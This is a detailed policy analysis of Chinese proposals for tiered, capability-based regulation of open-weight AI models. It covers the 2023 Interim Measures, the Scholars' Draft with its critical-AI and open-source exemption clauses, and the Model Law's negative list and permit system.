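# Chinese proposals for tiered governance of open-source AI models by capability

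## Open weights and current Chinese rules

Since 2023, Chinese legal and policy scholars have drafted several schemes for tiered governance (*fenji guanli*) of open-source AI models, in which rules grow stricter as a model becomes more capable or more sensitive. A developer could publish an ordinary model freely, but would need a safety assessment or a government permit to publish one near the top of the scale. Some versions would bar publication of those models altogether. These academic proposals have no legal force. Graded treatment also began to appear in practice in late 2026, in draft export controls on large models (October) and in a release policy from the Hangzhou developer DeepSeek (December).

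Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and US developers for 15.8% (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). The gap is wider among very large models. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, found that 15 organisations in China had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on the site since the start of 2025, compared with 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere.

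### What a developer publishes

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its output for a given input. A developer who releases open weights puts them online for anyone to download, run and modify, usually with the code needed to run them. Meinhardt and colleagues profile four leading Chinese model families (Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5) and list weights, architecture and code as the open parts of each.

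Open weights offer less than open-source software does. A programmer can read a program's source code, find a faulty line, fix it and rebuild the program. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, and rebuilding a model from scratch requires the training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. Many people therefore reserve "open source" for models whose makers also share the data and training code, which few do. The Chinese drafts use "open source" more broadly, often without defining it, and in practice the term mostly refers to models with open weights. The breadth of a legal exemption for "open source" depends on which sense its drafters had in mind.

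With hosted access, by contrast, a developer offers a model through an app or an application programming interface (API, a channel through which other programs send requests), and the weights stay on computers it owns or rents. Every request passes through a system the developer controls, so the developer can filter answers, keep logs, suspend an account, repair a fault or switch the model off.

Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these controls, because the copy runs on another person's machine without any contact with the developer. Deleting the original page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies, which their holders can upload elsewhere. Holders can also train the model further, which can remove its refusals of dangerous requests. Derivative models are common, and in September 2025, 63% of new ones on Hugging Face were built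 on Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source of data shows where open models end up, so researchers can only guess at their use from download counts and similar traces.

A copyright licence gives the developer little control over a model after release. Alibaba limited some versions of its 2024 model Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3, but both companies moved in 2025 to standard licences that allow almost any use. Even under a strict licence, the developer can only bring a claim against violators it can identify, and has no technical means of controlling the file. Any safeguard that depends on the developer therefore has to be in place before release, which is why the scholars focus so heavily on what should happen at release.

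### Filing, permits, lists and grades

The proposals draw on tools that Chinese regulators already use. The lightest is filing (*bei'an*), in which a company registers a service or an algorithm with a regulator. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider that is required to file must report its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. On paper, the provider is only giving notice and does not need approval.

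The requirements are heavier in practice. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a practitioners' guide to the rules as of mid-2026, describes filing and, where applicable, a security assessment as steps that providers of generative AI complete before launch. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) recounts that in July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 products connected with ChatGPT, and that the store's operator told the developers they lacked a permit required in China.

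In a security assessment, the provider or an outside body examines risks and safeguards. For generative AI, a national standard specifies much of what the assessment covers, including procedures to keep personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, the standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

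Chinese ministries cannot use their own departmental rules to create new permits that companies must obtain before acting; under the 2003 statute on administrative permits, a national permit needs a law or an act of the State Council, China's cabinet. The current rules on generative AI rank only as departmental rules, as the lawyer Zeng Lin explains in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). A tiered scheme that requires a permit to release models in its top tier therefore needs higher-ranking legislation, and the two most developed proposals are draft statutes.

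Permits often come with a negative list, which is a published list of activities that are barred or need a permit. Activities not on the list are regulated more lightly. Under China's negative list for market access, for example, any company may enter a line of business that is not listed. This approach is attractive for AI because it makes freedom the default, but officials have to keep updating the list because models that are exceptional one year are ordinary the next.

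Chinese law also tends to classify things by their importance and the harm they could do. The standard example, the Data Security Law of 2021, grades data by their importance to economic and social development and by the damage that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused them. Holders of "important data" have extra duties, and "core data", which bear on national security and the lifelines of the economy, come under the strictest control. Tiered governance applies this logic to models, but the fit is imperfect because data grades mainly govern how holders protect data they want to keep, while grades for open models would govern whether developers may release them openly.

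### The scope of the 2023 Interim Measures

The main rules now in force are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法). The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

Article 2 applies the Measures only to those who use generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without providing such a service. Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it supplies the service only through an API.

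The exclusion was deliberate. The April 2023 draft covered people who "develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public. Han Kun Law Offices' comparison of the draft and final texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the drafters deleted the word for research and development. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, attribute the change to public comments and judge that it greatly reduced the compliance burden on companies still building their models.

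Within that scope, the filing duty is narrower again. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly those that could shape what large numbers of people think or do. Applied to open models, the articles give these results:

| Activity | Within the Measures? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
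| Publishing weights for download, with no service attached | Generally no | The publisher generates no content for the public (Article 2) |
| Running a model inside a company or laboratory | No | Express exclusion (Article 2) |
| Opening a chatbot to the public in mainland China | Yes; filing if Article 17 applies | Articles 2 and 17 |
| Offering that public the same model through an API | Yes; filing if Article 17 applies | Articles 17 and 22 |
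| Running a public chatbot on someone else's open weights | Yes, and the duty falls on whoever runs it | Articles 2, 17 and 22 |

In an October 2025 article in *Science*, Zhu Yue of Tongji University and colleagues also say that a developer who releases a model on GitHub or Hugging Face needs no filing, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025). They call this an open-source exemption and count it among the strengths of the Chinese system.

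The label slightly overstates the freedom to publish weights. The Measures do not mention "open source" or "weights", and the freedom follows from how Article 2 describes a service. The Measures have no clause on open source that a regulator would need to change to narrow it. The freedom also covers only publishing. DeepSeek and Alibaba also run public chatbots, which are subject to the filing system, but they do not have to file a chatbot before putting the weights online.

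Courts have placed responsibility at a similar point. In one case, the Hangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement. The platform let users generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television character, with small add-on files that adapt an open-source image model. The court reasoned that the company had modified the model for particular uses, served end users directly and profited from the results, according to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*.

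The filing requirement in Article 17 does not depend on a model's capability. A modest chatbot with a wide audience has to file, while a far stronger model, such as one that can find and exploit software flaws, does not have to if its developer only publishes the weights. The Measures provide for "classified and graded" supervision in Article 3, and Article 16 requires the ministries to write graded rules or guidelines, but the text does not set the grades or specify what they should measure.

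### Rules since 2023

None of the later rules that Legal 500 surveys extends the filing duty to publishing weights alone. The September 2025 rules cover the labelling of AI-generated content, and the July 2026 rules cover companion services that imitate human personalities. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law put AI into a national statute for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting AI and supervising its safety, but it sets no detailed duties for companies. The Cyberspace Administration began an enforcement campaign in April 2026 that targeted missing filings, among other things, but the duty to file had not expanded.

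Of the current rules, the ethics review rules of March 2026 come closest to regulating the developer. They require an ethics committee inside the organisation to review most AI activities, and may require outside experts for some high-risk ones, including models with a significant impact on public opinion. The review can happen during development, before anyone offers the model as a service. However, it covers the activity, and no regulator has to approve the publication of the weights.

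The courts have moved towards leniency on liability. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that gives relief to open source. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained the relief in CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026) on the grounds that open-source developers give their work away, that others build on it, and that the developers cannot control what happens to it afterwards. Advocates of strict tiers cite the same lack of control to argue against leniency for the most dangerous models.

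Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, has drafted a regulation to promote the AI industry that includes a separate chapter on open source and proposes a "graded assessment" of open-source safety (Huang, 2026, *首次将"开源开放"设为独立章节 杭州"AI新规"请你来提意见*). The draft is open for comment until 27 August 2026. It shows that the idea of grading has reached official drafting, but it is weak evidence of what the central government will do, because it is local and mainly intended to help the industry.

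### The missing national law

China has no general AI law, and the government has published no official draft of one. The national legislature included the topic in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. Under the 2026 plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), the responsible bodies are to research and draft legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, which the legislature will take up as circumstances allow. The legislation is therefore a preparatory item with no date for a first reading. The State Council's plan, published the same day in May, goes further and calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation.

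Officials have since repeated the promise. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up the AI law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the commission, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the announcement, noted that the country still had no such law. Wang also spoke of transition periods for companies, supervised trials in particular industries, and continued encouragement of open development, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上"安全阀* (2026). Neither Caixin nor ifeng reported any plan to grade open models.

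Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a scholar close to the legislative process, told Legal Daily that China should legislate field by field and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. Until then, Zhi would move the requirements for algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules to legislation of higher legal rank. This change alone would not affect how the rules treat open weights, unless the drafters also changed the definition of a service.

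For now, then, anyone who wants to see how a Chinese statute might treat open models has to read unofficial texts. Besides journal articles and commentary, some in favour of keeping most open release free and some in favour of withholding the most sensitive models, these are the main ones:

- **Model Artificial Intelligence Law** ("Model Law"), versions 1.0 (2023) to 3.0 (2025), by a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It would require permits for listed activities. Unofficial.
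- **Artificial Intelligence Law (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars)** ("Scholars' Draft"), March 2024, by a group including Zhang Linghan. It combines an exemption for open source with extra duties for "critical AI". Unofficial.
- **Expert draft of an Artificial Intelligence Law**, version 1.0, October 2026, by Zhejiang University's law school and allied institutes. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Unofficial.

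## The Scholars' Draft: exempt open source, regulate critical AI

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a complete draft statute of 96 articles. Despite its title, the text is unofficial. Six of its seven drafters, including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, teach at universities. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The Scholars' Draft would exempt free open-source AI from the law and place extra duties on a class of systems called critical AI. It has no rule for a model that belongs to both groups.

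The drafters gave their reasons two months later in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a set of short signed essays in a Beihang University journal. Zhang described China as a "leading chaser" in AI and argued that the law should give companies lighter duties and some room for mistakes. Cheng feared that uniform rules would slow China's effort to catch up, and pointed out that the EU and the United States were then reserving their heaviest duties for the riskiest or most powerful systems.

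### Grades and the four types of critical AI

Article 19 would commit the state to supporting open-source platforms, communities and projects, and to encouraging companies to publish source code, hardware designs and application services. It leaves licensing, intellectual property and the division of responsibility largely to private agreements and industry norms. It gives developers no specific right, and its list of things to publish omits model weights.

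Under Article 61, regulators would grade AI by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm it could do to national security, the public interest or the rights of individuals and organisations. These criteria are close to those in the Data Security Law. Regulators would write the grading standards and adjust them as technology, industries and uses change. The draft does not set the number of grades or the duties for each. It defines only one grade, critical AI, and all other AI covered by the law is ordinary AI until regulators divide it further.

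Zhang's essay presents adjustable standards as a way to avoid blanket regulation and keep pace with an unpredictable technology. Zhou Hui, who led the rival Model Law and contributed to the same collection, was more worried that unclear standards would prevent companies from planning and make compliance more expensive. Zhou's group preferred a negative list with permits.

Article 50 lists four types of critical AI:

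- AI applied to critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems, such as those for power or finance, whose failure could seriously harm the country;
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights and interests, such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use;
- other cases that laws and administrative regulations specify.

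The infrastructure and personal-rights types depend mostly on how a system is used. A developer who publishes weights can't know whether a power company or a hospital will adopt them, so the foundation-model type matters most at release. Article 50 measures such models by their resources and popularity, whereas Zhang's essay describes them as models at a certain level of *capability*. A compact model could be unusually capable in virology or hacking but need little compute and have few users, so it would not qualify as a large foundation model under the article's wording.

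Scale of use also creates a timing problem. The English translation joins compute, parameters and scale of use with "and". If a model must meet all three criteria, a new model could not qualify on the day its developer publishes the weights, because hardly anyone is using it yet.

### Registration after designation

Under Article 62, the state, rather than the provider, would identify critical AI and announce the results. Article 53 would then give the provider seven working days from receiving the notice to register on a national AI supervision platform, and the regulator would have 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material.

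The article therefore does not require a company to register a model before publishing its weights. The registration deadline runs from a notice about a model that already exists and may already have many users. If the company and the regulator both use all the time allowed, the regulator records the filing 37 working days after the notice, by which time copies of an open model could be on thousands of machines. Article 49 requires permits only where another law or administrative regulation does, so it would allow for a permit system without creating one.

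Article 42, which applies to both ordinary and critical AI, is the draft's closest equivalent to a pre-release check. Developers and providers must assess security risks before they provide a product or service, and again after significant changes. They can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else, and they must keep the report for at least three years. The report must cover bias and discrimination, effects on the public interest and individual rights, security risks, compliance with ethics review, and whether the safeguards suit the level of risk. The article names no dangerous capabilities to test for, does not require companies to send the report to a regulator, and sets no result that would block a release.

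Designation as critical AI brings continuing duties for developers and providers. Several of these duties assume that the company still controls the system, which makes them hard to apply to published weights:

| Duty for critical AI | Effect on weights already published |
|---|---|
| Set up a security department and name a responsible person (Article 52) | Works as written, because it concerns the company |
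| Assess risks at least once a year, fix problems promptly and report to the regulator (Article 54) | The company can test and report, but its fixes reach only new versions |
| Monitor risks and disclose them to users (Article 55) | The company can post a warning, but cannot trace everyone who holds a copy |
| Keep an emergency plan and activate it after an incident; the company may interrupt operation (Article 56) | The company can suspend its own service, but not other people's copies |
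| Report a merger, division or dissolution and handle the AI as the regulator requires (Article 57) | The regulator can instruct the company, but the copies stay in circulation |

Article 62 would let regulators assess critical systems against national standards or commission outside certifiers to do so, carry out random inspections and tests, propose improvements, and order audits when necessary. Open weights would make testing easier, since inspectors could download a model and examine it without the company's help. But the improvements they propose would face the same limit as the company's own repairs.

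Article 77 adds duties for developers of general AI, which Article 94 defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that is usable in multiple fields. The Chinese term can also mean artificial general intelligence, but the definition does not require human-level ability and arguably covers any current general-purpose language model, including small ones. Developers would have to make these systems safe through "value alignment" (training a system to act in line with human values) and other techniques, improve their transparency, assess their safety regularly and report the results to the regulator. The assessments must consider the system's capabilities, which no other assessment duty in the draft mentions. Article 77 does not require an assessment before release.

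Article 82 sets fines of up to 1 million yuan for companies that refuse to correct a violation of these rules. In serious cases the maximum is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and the regulator can also suspend the business. In civil claims under Article 85, the provider of a critical AI system that causes harm is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault, while the provider of ordinary AI is liable if it has failed to meet its duties under the law.

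### Relief from joint liability and from the law itself

Article 90 assigns liability when someone builds on a foundation model and breaks the law. Whoever develops, provides or uses the derivative is liable. The provider of the original model shares liability only if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to take the necessary measures. The liability is then joint and several, so a victim can claim the full amount from either party. The article exempts providers of open-source foundation models from this shared liability.

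The relief is wide because it extends to a provider that knows about the abuse. In the Beihang collection, Han Xuzhi, another of the drafters, defends special treatment by arguing that open-source providers can hardly control what others do with their models, and that the open-source ecosystem is an important part of the industry. The point about control is right for copies that people have already downloaded, but less convincing where the developer can still act, such as by ending downloads of a version that criminals are known to favour or holding back a more capable successor.

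The drafters' essays also differ on how far the relief should go. Zhang puts liability on the downstream party but adds that providers of foundation models should have an appropriate duty of care. Cheng calls for exempting open-source models from liability, without that qualification. Article 90 is closer to Cheng's position.

A second paragraph of Article 90, less favourable to open source, requires the developer of a foundation model to sign an agreement or a standard contract with those who build on it, covering the scope of authorisation, usage restrictions, risk handling and liability. The paragraph makes no exception for open-source models. A public copyright licence might count as a standard contract, but the permissive licences of DeepSeek and Alibaba would fit these requirements poorly.

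In the Ultraman case that Just Security describes, Article 90 would also make the platform liable for its derivative, but the developer of the underlying open-source model would not be liable.

Article 95 goes much further, providing that the law "shall not apply" to personal or family use of AI, scientific research, or free and open-source AI. The draft would not require exempt developers to assess risks, report incidents or register, but other laws, such as the Civil Code and the Cybersecurity Law, would still apply to them.

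The relief in Article 90 is still useful despite this exemption. A developer might publish a model's weights but charge large companies to use it. If the model counts as open-source but not free, the law still applies to it, but Article 90 protects its provider from joint liability for derivatives.

### When a free open model is also critical AI

Suppose a company trains a very large foundation model, publishes the weights free of charge and attracts millions of users. The model meets Article 50's criteria for compute, parameters and use. The regulator identifies it as critical AI and sends a notice, and the company has seven working days to register. But if the model is free and open-source AI, Article 95 exempts it from the whole law, including the articles on designation, registration and yearly assessment, so the company could ignore the notice.

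Jernite and colleagues' count of very large open models suggests that many Chinese ones could raise this question. Cheung and Wang report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the Beijing company Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, after the model had ranked first on a frontend coding leaderboard.

Read literally, Article 95 overrides the critical-AI rules and exempts the model from all of them. The article has no exception for critical AI, and Zhang's essay proposes the open-source exemption and the critical-AI regime side by side, without suggesting that one limits the other. But the literal wording exempts too much. If the exemption covers the model itself, no matter who uses it, then the law also doesn't apply to a power company that runs a free model in its control room or a hospital that uses one to help choose treatments.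 Even the 2023 Interim Measures are stricter in one respect, because they apply to anyone who runs a public chatbot on someone else's open weights.

Han's essay supports a narrower exemption that covers only the act of giving a model away. Han sorts the exceptions by activity. Pure research is exempt from the rules on development, free open-source release from the rules on provision, and personal use from the rules on use. This fits Article 2, under which the law governs activities. The law would still cover the power company, the hospital, and a start-up that sells a product built on free weights.

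Under Han's approach, a company that publishes its model's weights for free would keep its duties as a *developer* even though its release as a *provider* is exempt, because Han would regulate development whenever the product ends up with third parties or the public. The company would still have to do the yearly risk assessment in Article 54, which applies to developers as well as providers, and meet the duties on general AI in Article 77. It would not have to register under Article 53, which applies only to providers. Oddly, the regulator would then receive yearly reports from a company that did not have to register. Yet Han also warns that extra duties on providers of free open-source AI would damage the ecosystem, and the provider and the developer are often the same company.

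A regulator that wanted the law to cover large open models could argue that the critical-AI rules override the open-source exemption. China's Legislation Law gives special provisions priority over general ones from the same lawmaking body, and the draft's Articles 61 and 62 describe the supervision of critical AI as special. But a company could reply that the exemption is the special provision. Also, if the exemption puts a model outside the law's scope, the law's special rules do not apply to it either.

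Of these approaches, Han's fits the draft as a whole best, and a drafter supports it. But it still leaves the publisher of a very large free model outside the registration system. The argument from special rules would produce the result a tiered scheme needs, but it has the weakest support in the text. A legislature could settle the matter by adding a clause to Article 95. The EU's AI Act has such a clause, which withdraws its relief for open-source general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

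### Terms the draft leaves undefined

Article 94 defines artificial intelligence, developers, providers, users and general AI. It does not define "free", "open-source" or "foundation model".

The drafters' essays use the Chinese word *mianfei*, which means free of charge, not free in the sense of "free software". The test is therefore presumably price, but the draft does not specify whether free weights are enough or the developer must also forgo income from related services. This matters because leading developers publish weights partly for commercial reasons. In an interview that Cheung and Wang cite, Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), described open-sourcing as a way to become famous and still earn money through an API or other collaborations. If such income disqualifies a model, the exemption would cover hobbyists and universities but few of the strongest Chinese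 models. If free weights are enough, most of those models could qualify, and their developers might try to extend the exemption to the paid API.

The meaning of "open-source" is just as uncertain. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei (2026) argue in *从代码开源到权重开放* that open weights depart from the traditional spirit of open source in their legal nature and licence terms, so the label no longer fits. A court that took the traditional view could decide that a model with secret training data is not open-source, and its developer would lose the relief in both Article 90 and Article 95. A looser definition could let a company claim the exemption for weights whose licence forbids many uses.

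The size threshold has no number. "A certain level" could mean any amount of compute, any parameter count and any measure of use, from downloads to monthly users, and regulators would have to choose. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Cheng and another drafter, Zheng Zhifeng, argued for a law that states principles and leaves the details to later rules. A fixed number in a statute would also soon be out of date, so it makes sense to let regulators set the threshold. But this doesn't justify leaving "free" and "open-source" undefined, because whether regulators have any power over a model depends on what those terms mean.

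### Zhang Linghan's later work and the state of the draft

After the draft appeared, Zhang Linghan (2024) argued in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* that China's AI law should aim to promote development, consist of general provisions and be improved step by step.

Zhang wrote about open source again in 2025, in an article with He Jiaxin in the journal *Law-Based Society*, "Legal Safeguards for Responsible Innovation in Open-Source Artificial Intelligence". Cheung and Wang cite the article and count Zhang among the prominent experts who have argued for tiered and classified regulation. This suggests that Zhang does not want to leave all open models unregulated, but someone who supports tiers could resolve the conflict in the draft in several ways. Cheung and Wang do not say that Zhang has proposed any threshold, test before release or change to Article 95.

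By April 2026, Zhang was praising China's habit of making narrow rules quickly. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a series of measures, from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 rules on AI companions, that each addressed a concrete problem. Zhang values this approach because it responds to observable risks instead of hypothetical ones and focuses on how people use a technology. Zhang also credits the 2023 Interim Measures with regulating mainly services while leaving room to develop models.

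The essay does not mention open source, and Zhang still expects a more comprehensive AI law. But its reasoning fits poorly with the foundation-model type in Article 50, which would single out a model for its size and reach before anyone had shown that it caused harm. It fits even less well with a rule that blocks the release of weights. Such a rule has to act on a prediction, because regulators who wait until the harm is observable can no longer recall the copies.

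The draft may not have changed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), and reproduces an October 2024 copy with a warning that it may have been revised since. In April 2025, MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported on an "updated academic proposal" that would clarify fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models and strengthen protection from liability for generative AI services. Both subjects appear in the Scholars' Draft, but the notice does not name the proposal. It could equally be the Model Law, since Zhou Hui's group had released version 3.0 of that text five days earlier, on 29 March, according to Yang Xingfang's *智能向善的新解法* (2025).

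## The Model Law: permits for listed activities

Under the Scholars' Draft, a company could publish a model before the state designated it as critical AI. The Model Law, drafted by Zhou Hui's group, would instead have regulators publish a list of sensitive AI products and services, and anyone who wanted to develop or provide one would need a permit first. Most other providers would only have to make a filing.

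*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, dates version 1.0 of the Model Law to 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect. Version 1.1 followed three weeks later and version 2.0 on 16 April 2024, almost a year before version 3.0. All the versions are unofficial, though the drafters have some standing. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the group behind version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. This standing does not guarantee that their drafts will influence the law. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* recounts that a team of scholars drafted a personal information law in 2005 at a government office's request, but little of that draft is visible in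 the 2021 statute.

### From the list to the permit

Version 1.0 has 73 articles, available in Chinese and English in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Article 12 would put a new National AI Office in charge, and Article 23 would have it lead in drawing up the negative list and periodically updating it.

The office would consider how important a type of AI is to economic and social development. It would also consider the harm to national security, the public interest, private rights or economic order if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, illegally obtained or illegally used it. The wording follows the Data Security Law and suits closed systems better than open ones, because nobody can illegally obtain weights that a developer gives away, and a permissive licence makes altering them lawful. Illegal use is the event in the article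 that most clearly covers abuse of an open model. The article does not mention accidents, or harm from malfunctions that involve no attacker.

The draft contains no list and no examples. Article 73 would require the office to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect and to publish later revisions promptly. It sets no transition period for products that a revision adds, so a company could learn that a model it already offers now needs a permit.

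Article 24 requires a permit before a listed activity starts, whether that activity is development or provision. Under Article 25, the applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must also have specialist staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance, as well as management systems, technical safeguards, an emergency plan, premises and money. A large company could meet these conditions, but the informal volunteer groups that run some open-source projects could not apply, and a foreign developer would need a legal entity in China.

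Article 26 lists the paperwork, which includes a safety assessment report. The draft does not specify which capabilities the assessment should test or what result would lead to a refusal. The office makes a preliminary check within ten working days and decides within 45 days of accepting the application, or 55 with an extension. The draft does not treat a missed deadline as approval.

Each permit states its duration and scope. Under Article 29, the holder must apply again if it goes beyond that scope, or if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk. The publisher of an open model would struggle to comply, because other people find new uses for the weights without telling it. Under Article 28, the office can suspend a permit after a major safety incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties, and can revoke it if the problems continue. Revocation would not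 affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Anyone who acts without a permit faces an order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 63). The article sets no fixed sum as an alternative, so the fine would mean little to a publisher with no revenue. As written, the article punishes violations of Article 32, which lets people ask the office for explanations, but the drafters must have meant Article 24.

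Article 44 requires a filing for activities not on the list, much like the existing one for recommendation algorithms. Providers must submit a safety self-assessment within ten working days after they start offering the product or service, and the regulator has 30 working days to record a complete filing. All developers and providers must also carry out security testing before they put AI into use or on the market (Article 33), but the regulator would receive an open model's self-assessment only after the weights were released.

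### Publishing weights as "provision"

The Model Law does not mention weights or define "provision". Article 71 does define artificial intelligence, which includes "models" along with data, interfaces and devices. It also defines a provider as anyone who provides AI for commercial purposes, or to the public for any purpose. A company that puts a model online for anyone to download seems to fit that definition, even if it charges nothing.

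The English translation obscures this slightly by describing the non-commercial provider as someone who offers AI services to the public. The Chinese text doesn't mention services at that point. The Chinese definition of a developer also covers only those who do nothing beyond research and development, such as designing algorithms and training and testing models, so it excludes a company that trains a model and then releases it.

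Zhou Hui's essay on version 2.0 in the Beihang collection also treats open release as one way of providing AI, since it refers to those who "provide" AI in a free and open-source manner.

For a listed model, the answer hardly affects whether the developer needs a permit, because Article 24 requires one before development, and so before training begins. Publishing the weights would also have to fall within the permit's scope, so a company with permission only to develop a model would need to apply again before releasing it.

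The second paragraph of Article 24 bans developing or providing listed *AI* without a permit, and that term includes models. On the best reading, then, a listed open model would need a permit before training and another, or a broader one, before release. A company might still object that the list covers "products and services" and that a file of weights is only raw material for them, but the wording of the ban makes this objection weak. A legislature could remove the remaining doubt by defining "provision".

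A requirement to get a permit before training is hard to base on capability, because developers cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained and tested it. The list would therefore have to describe models by something known in advance, such as their purpose or planned training compute. Otherwise, a company could discover only after training that it had needed a permit.

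The meaning of "provision" matters more for unlisted models. If it includes publishing weights, version 1.0 would require a filing for every public release, even of a student's small derivative model. Under the Interim Measures, publishing weights alone generally requires no filing. On that reading, version 1.0 would have tightened the rules for ordinary open models, although the Model Law is known for concentrating on the riskiest activities. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that the Cyberspace Administration's registers held 2,579 algorithms by August 2024, and a duty to file every public release would have added many more.

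### Duties on listed providers and foundation models

A company with a permit for a listed model would still have other obligations. As a developer, it would have to keep technical documents, run a quality management system and assess safety during development (Article 42). As a provider, it would have to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time during autonomous operation (Article 50). A company can build such a control into its own service, but it cannot guarantee that someone who downloads the weights will keep it. If the office applied Article 50 strictly, it could hardly approve the open release of any listed model that can act autonomously. The permit system would then effectively ban publishing those weights, although the draft contains no explicit ban.

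Article 43 adds six duties for developers of foundation models, whether or not the models are on the list. The draft does not define the term and sets no size threshold, so the article could apply to a university as well as to Alibaba. These developers must:

- manage risks to national security, the public, private rights and economic order;
- set up systems for managing the model and its data;
- write fair rules for using the model, which spell out the duties of those who build on it, and not abuse a dominant market position;
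- help other developers and providers meet their obligations;
- stop serving those who seriously violate the law, or take similar measures;
- set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a yearly social responsibility report.

Several of these duties closely resemble those that Article 58 of China's Personal Information Protection Law places on large internet platforms. Qiheng Chen, a contributor to DigiChina's forum, interpreted them as recognition that foundation model providers act as gatekeepers. The comparison works for a company that sells access through an API, because it can cut off a customer much as a shopping platform can remove a seller, but a company that has released its model's weights can't cut off users in this way.

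Article 43 gives regulators one tool that the list does not, because the outside supervisory body would watch the model's development and could raise concerns before release even if the model needed no permit. However, the draft gives this body no power to delay publication and does not require it to report to the regulator.

### Open source in versions 1.0 to 3.0

Version 1.0 mentions open source only in Article 16, on computing infrastructure, where the state encourages universities, companies and others to build open-source development platforms and communities. Version 1.0 does not exempt open models from permits or filing, or give them special relief from liability. Chen criticised this lack of separate treatment, arguing that some open models come from researchers who cannot afford continuing compliance work, and that such models put competitive pressure on dominant firms with closed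 models.

In response, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) kept the negative list but added rules on open source. According to Zhou's essay, these rules support open-source platforms, communities, projects and foundations, provide for compliance guidelines written for open source, and encourage public bodies to buy open-source AI that meets national standards. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) presented open source as one of the two main additions.

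The filing duty also shrank. According to Zhou, providers off the list would have to file only once they reached a certain number of users, and anyone who only does research and development would not have to file. The research exemption mostly confirms version 1.0, whose Article 44 already applied only to providers. The user threshold is new and would spare most small open projects, but it is hard to apply to downloaded weights. If one person downloads a model and offers it to a million customers, the regulator could count one user or a million.

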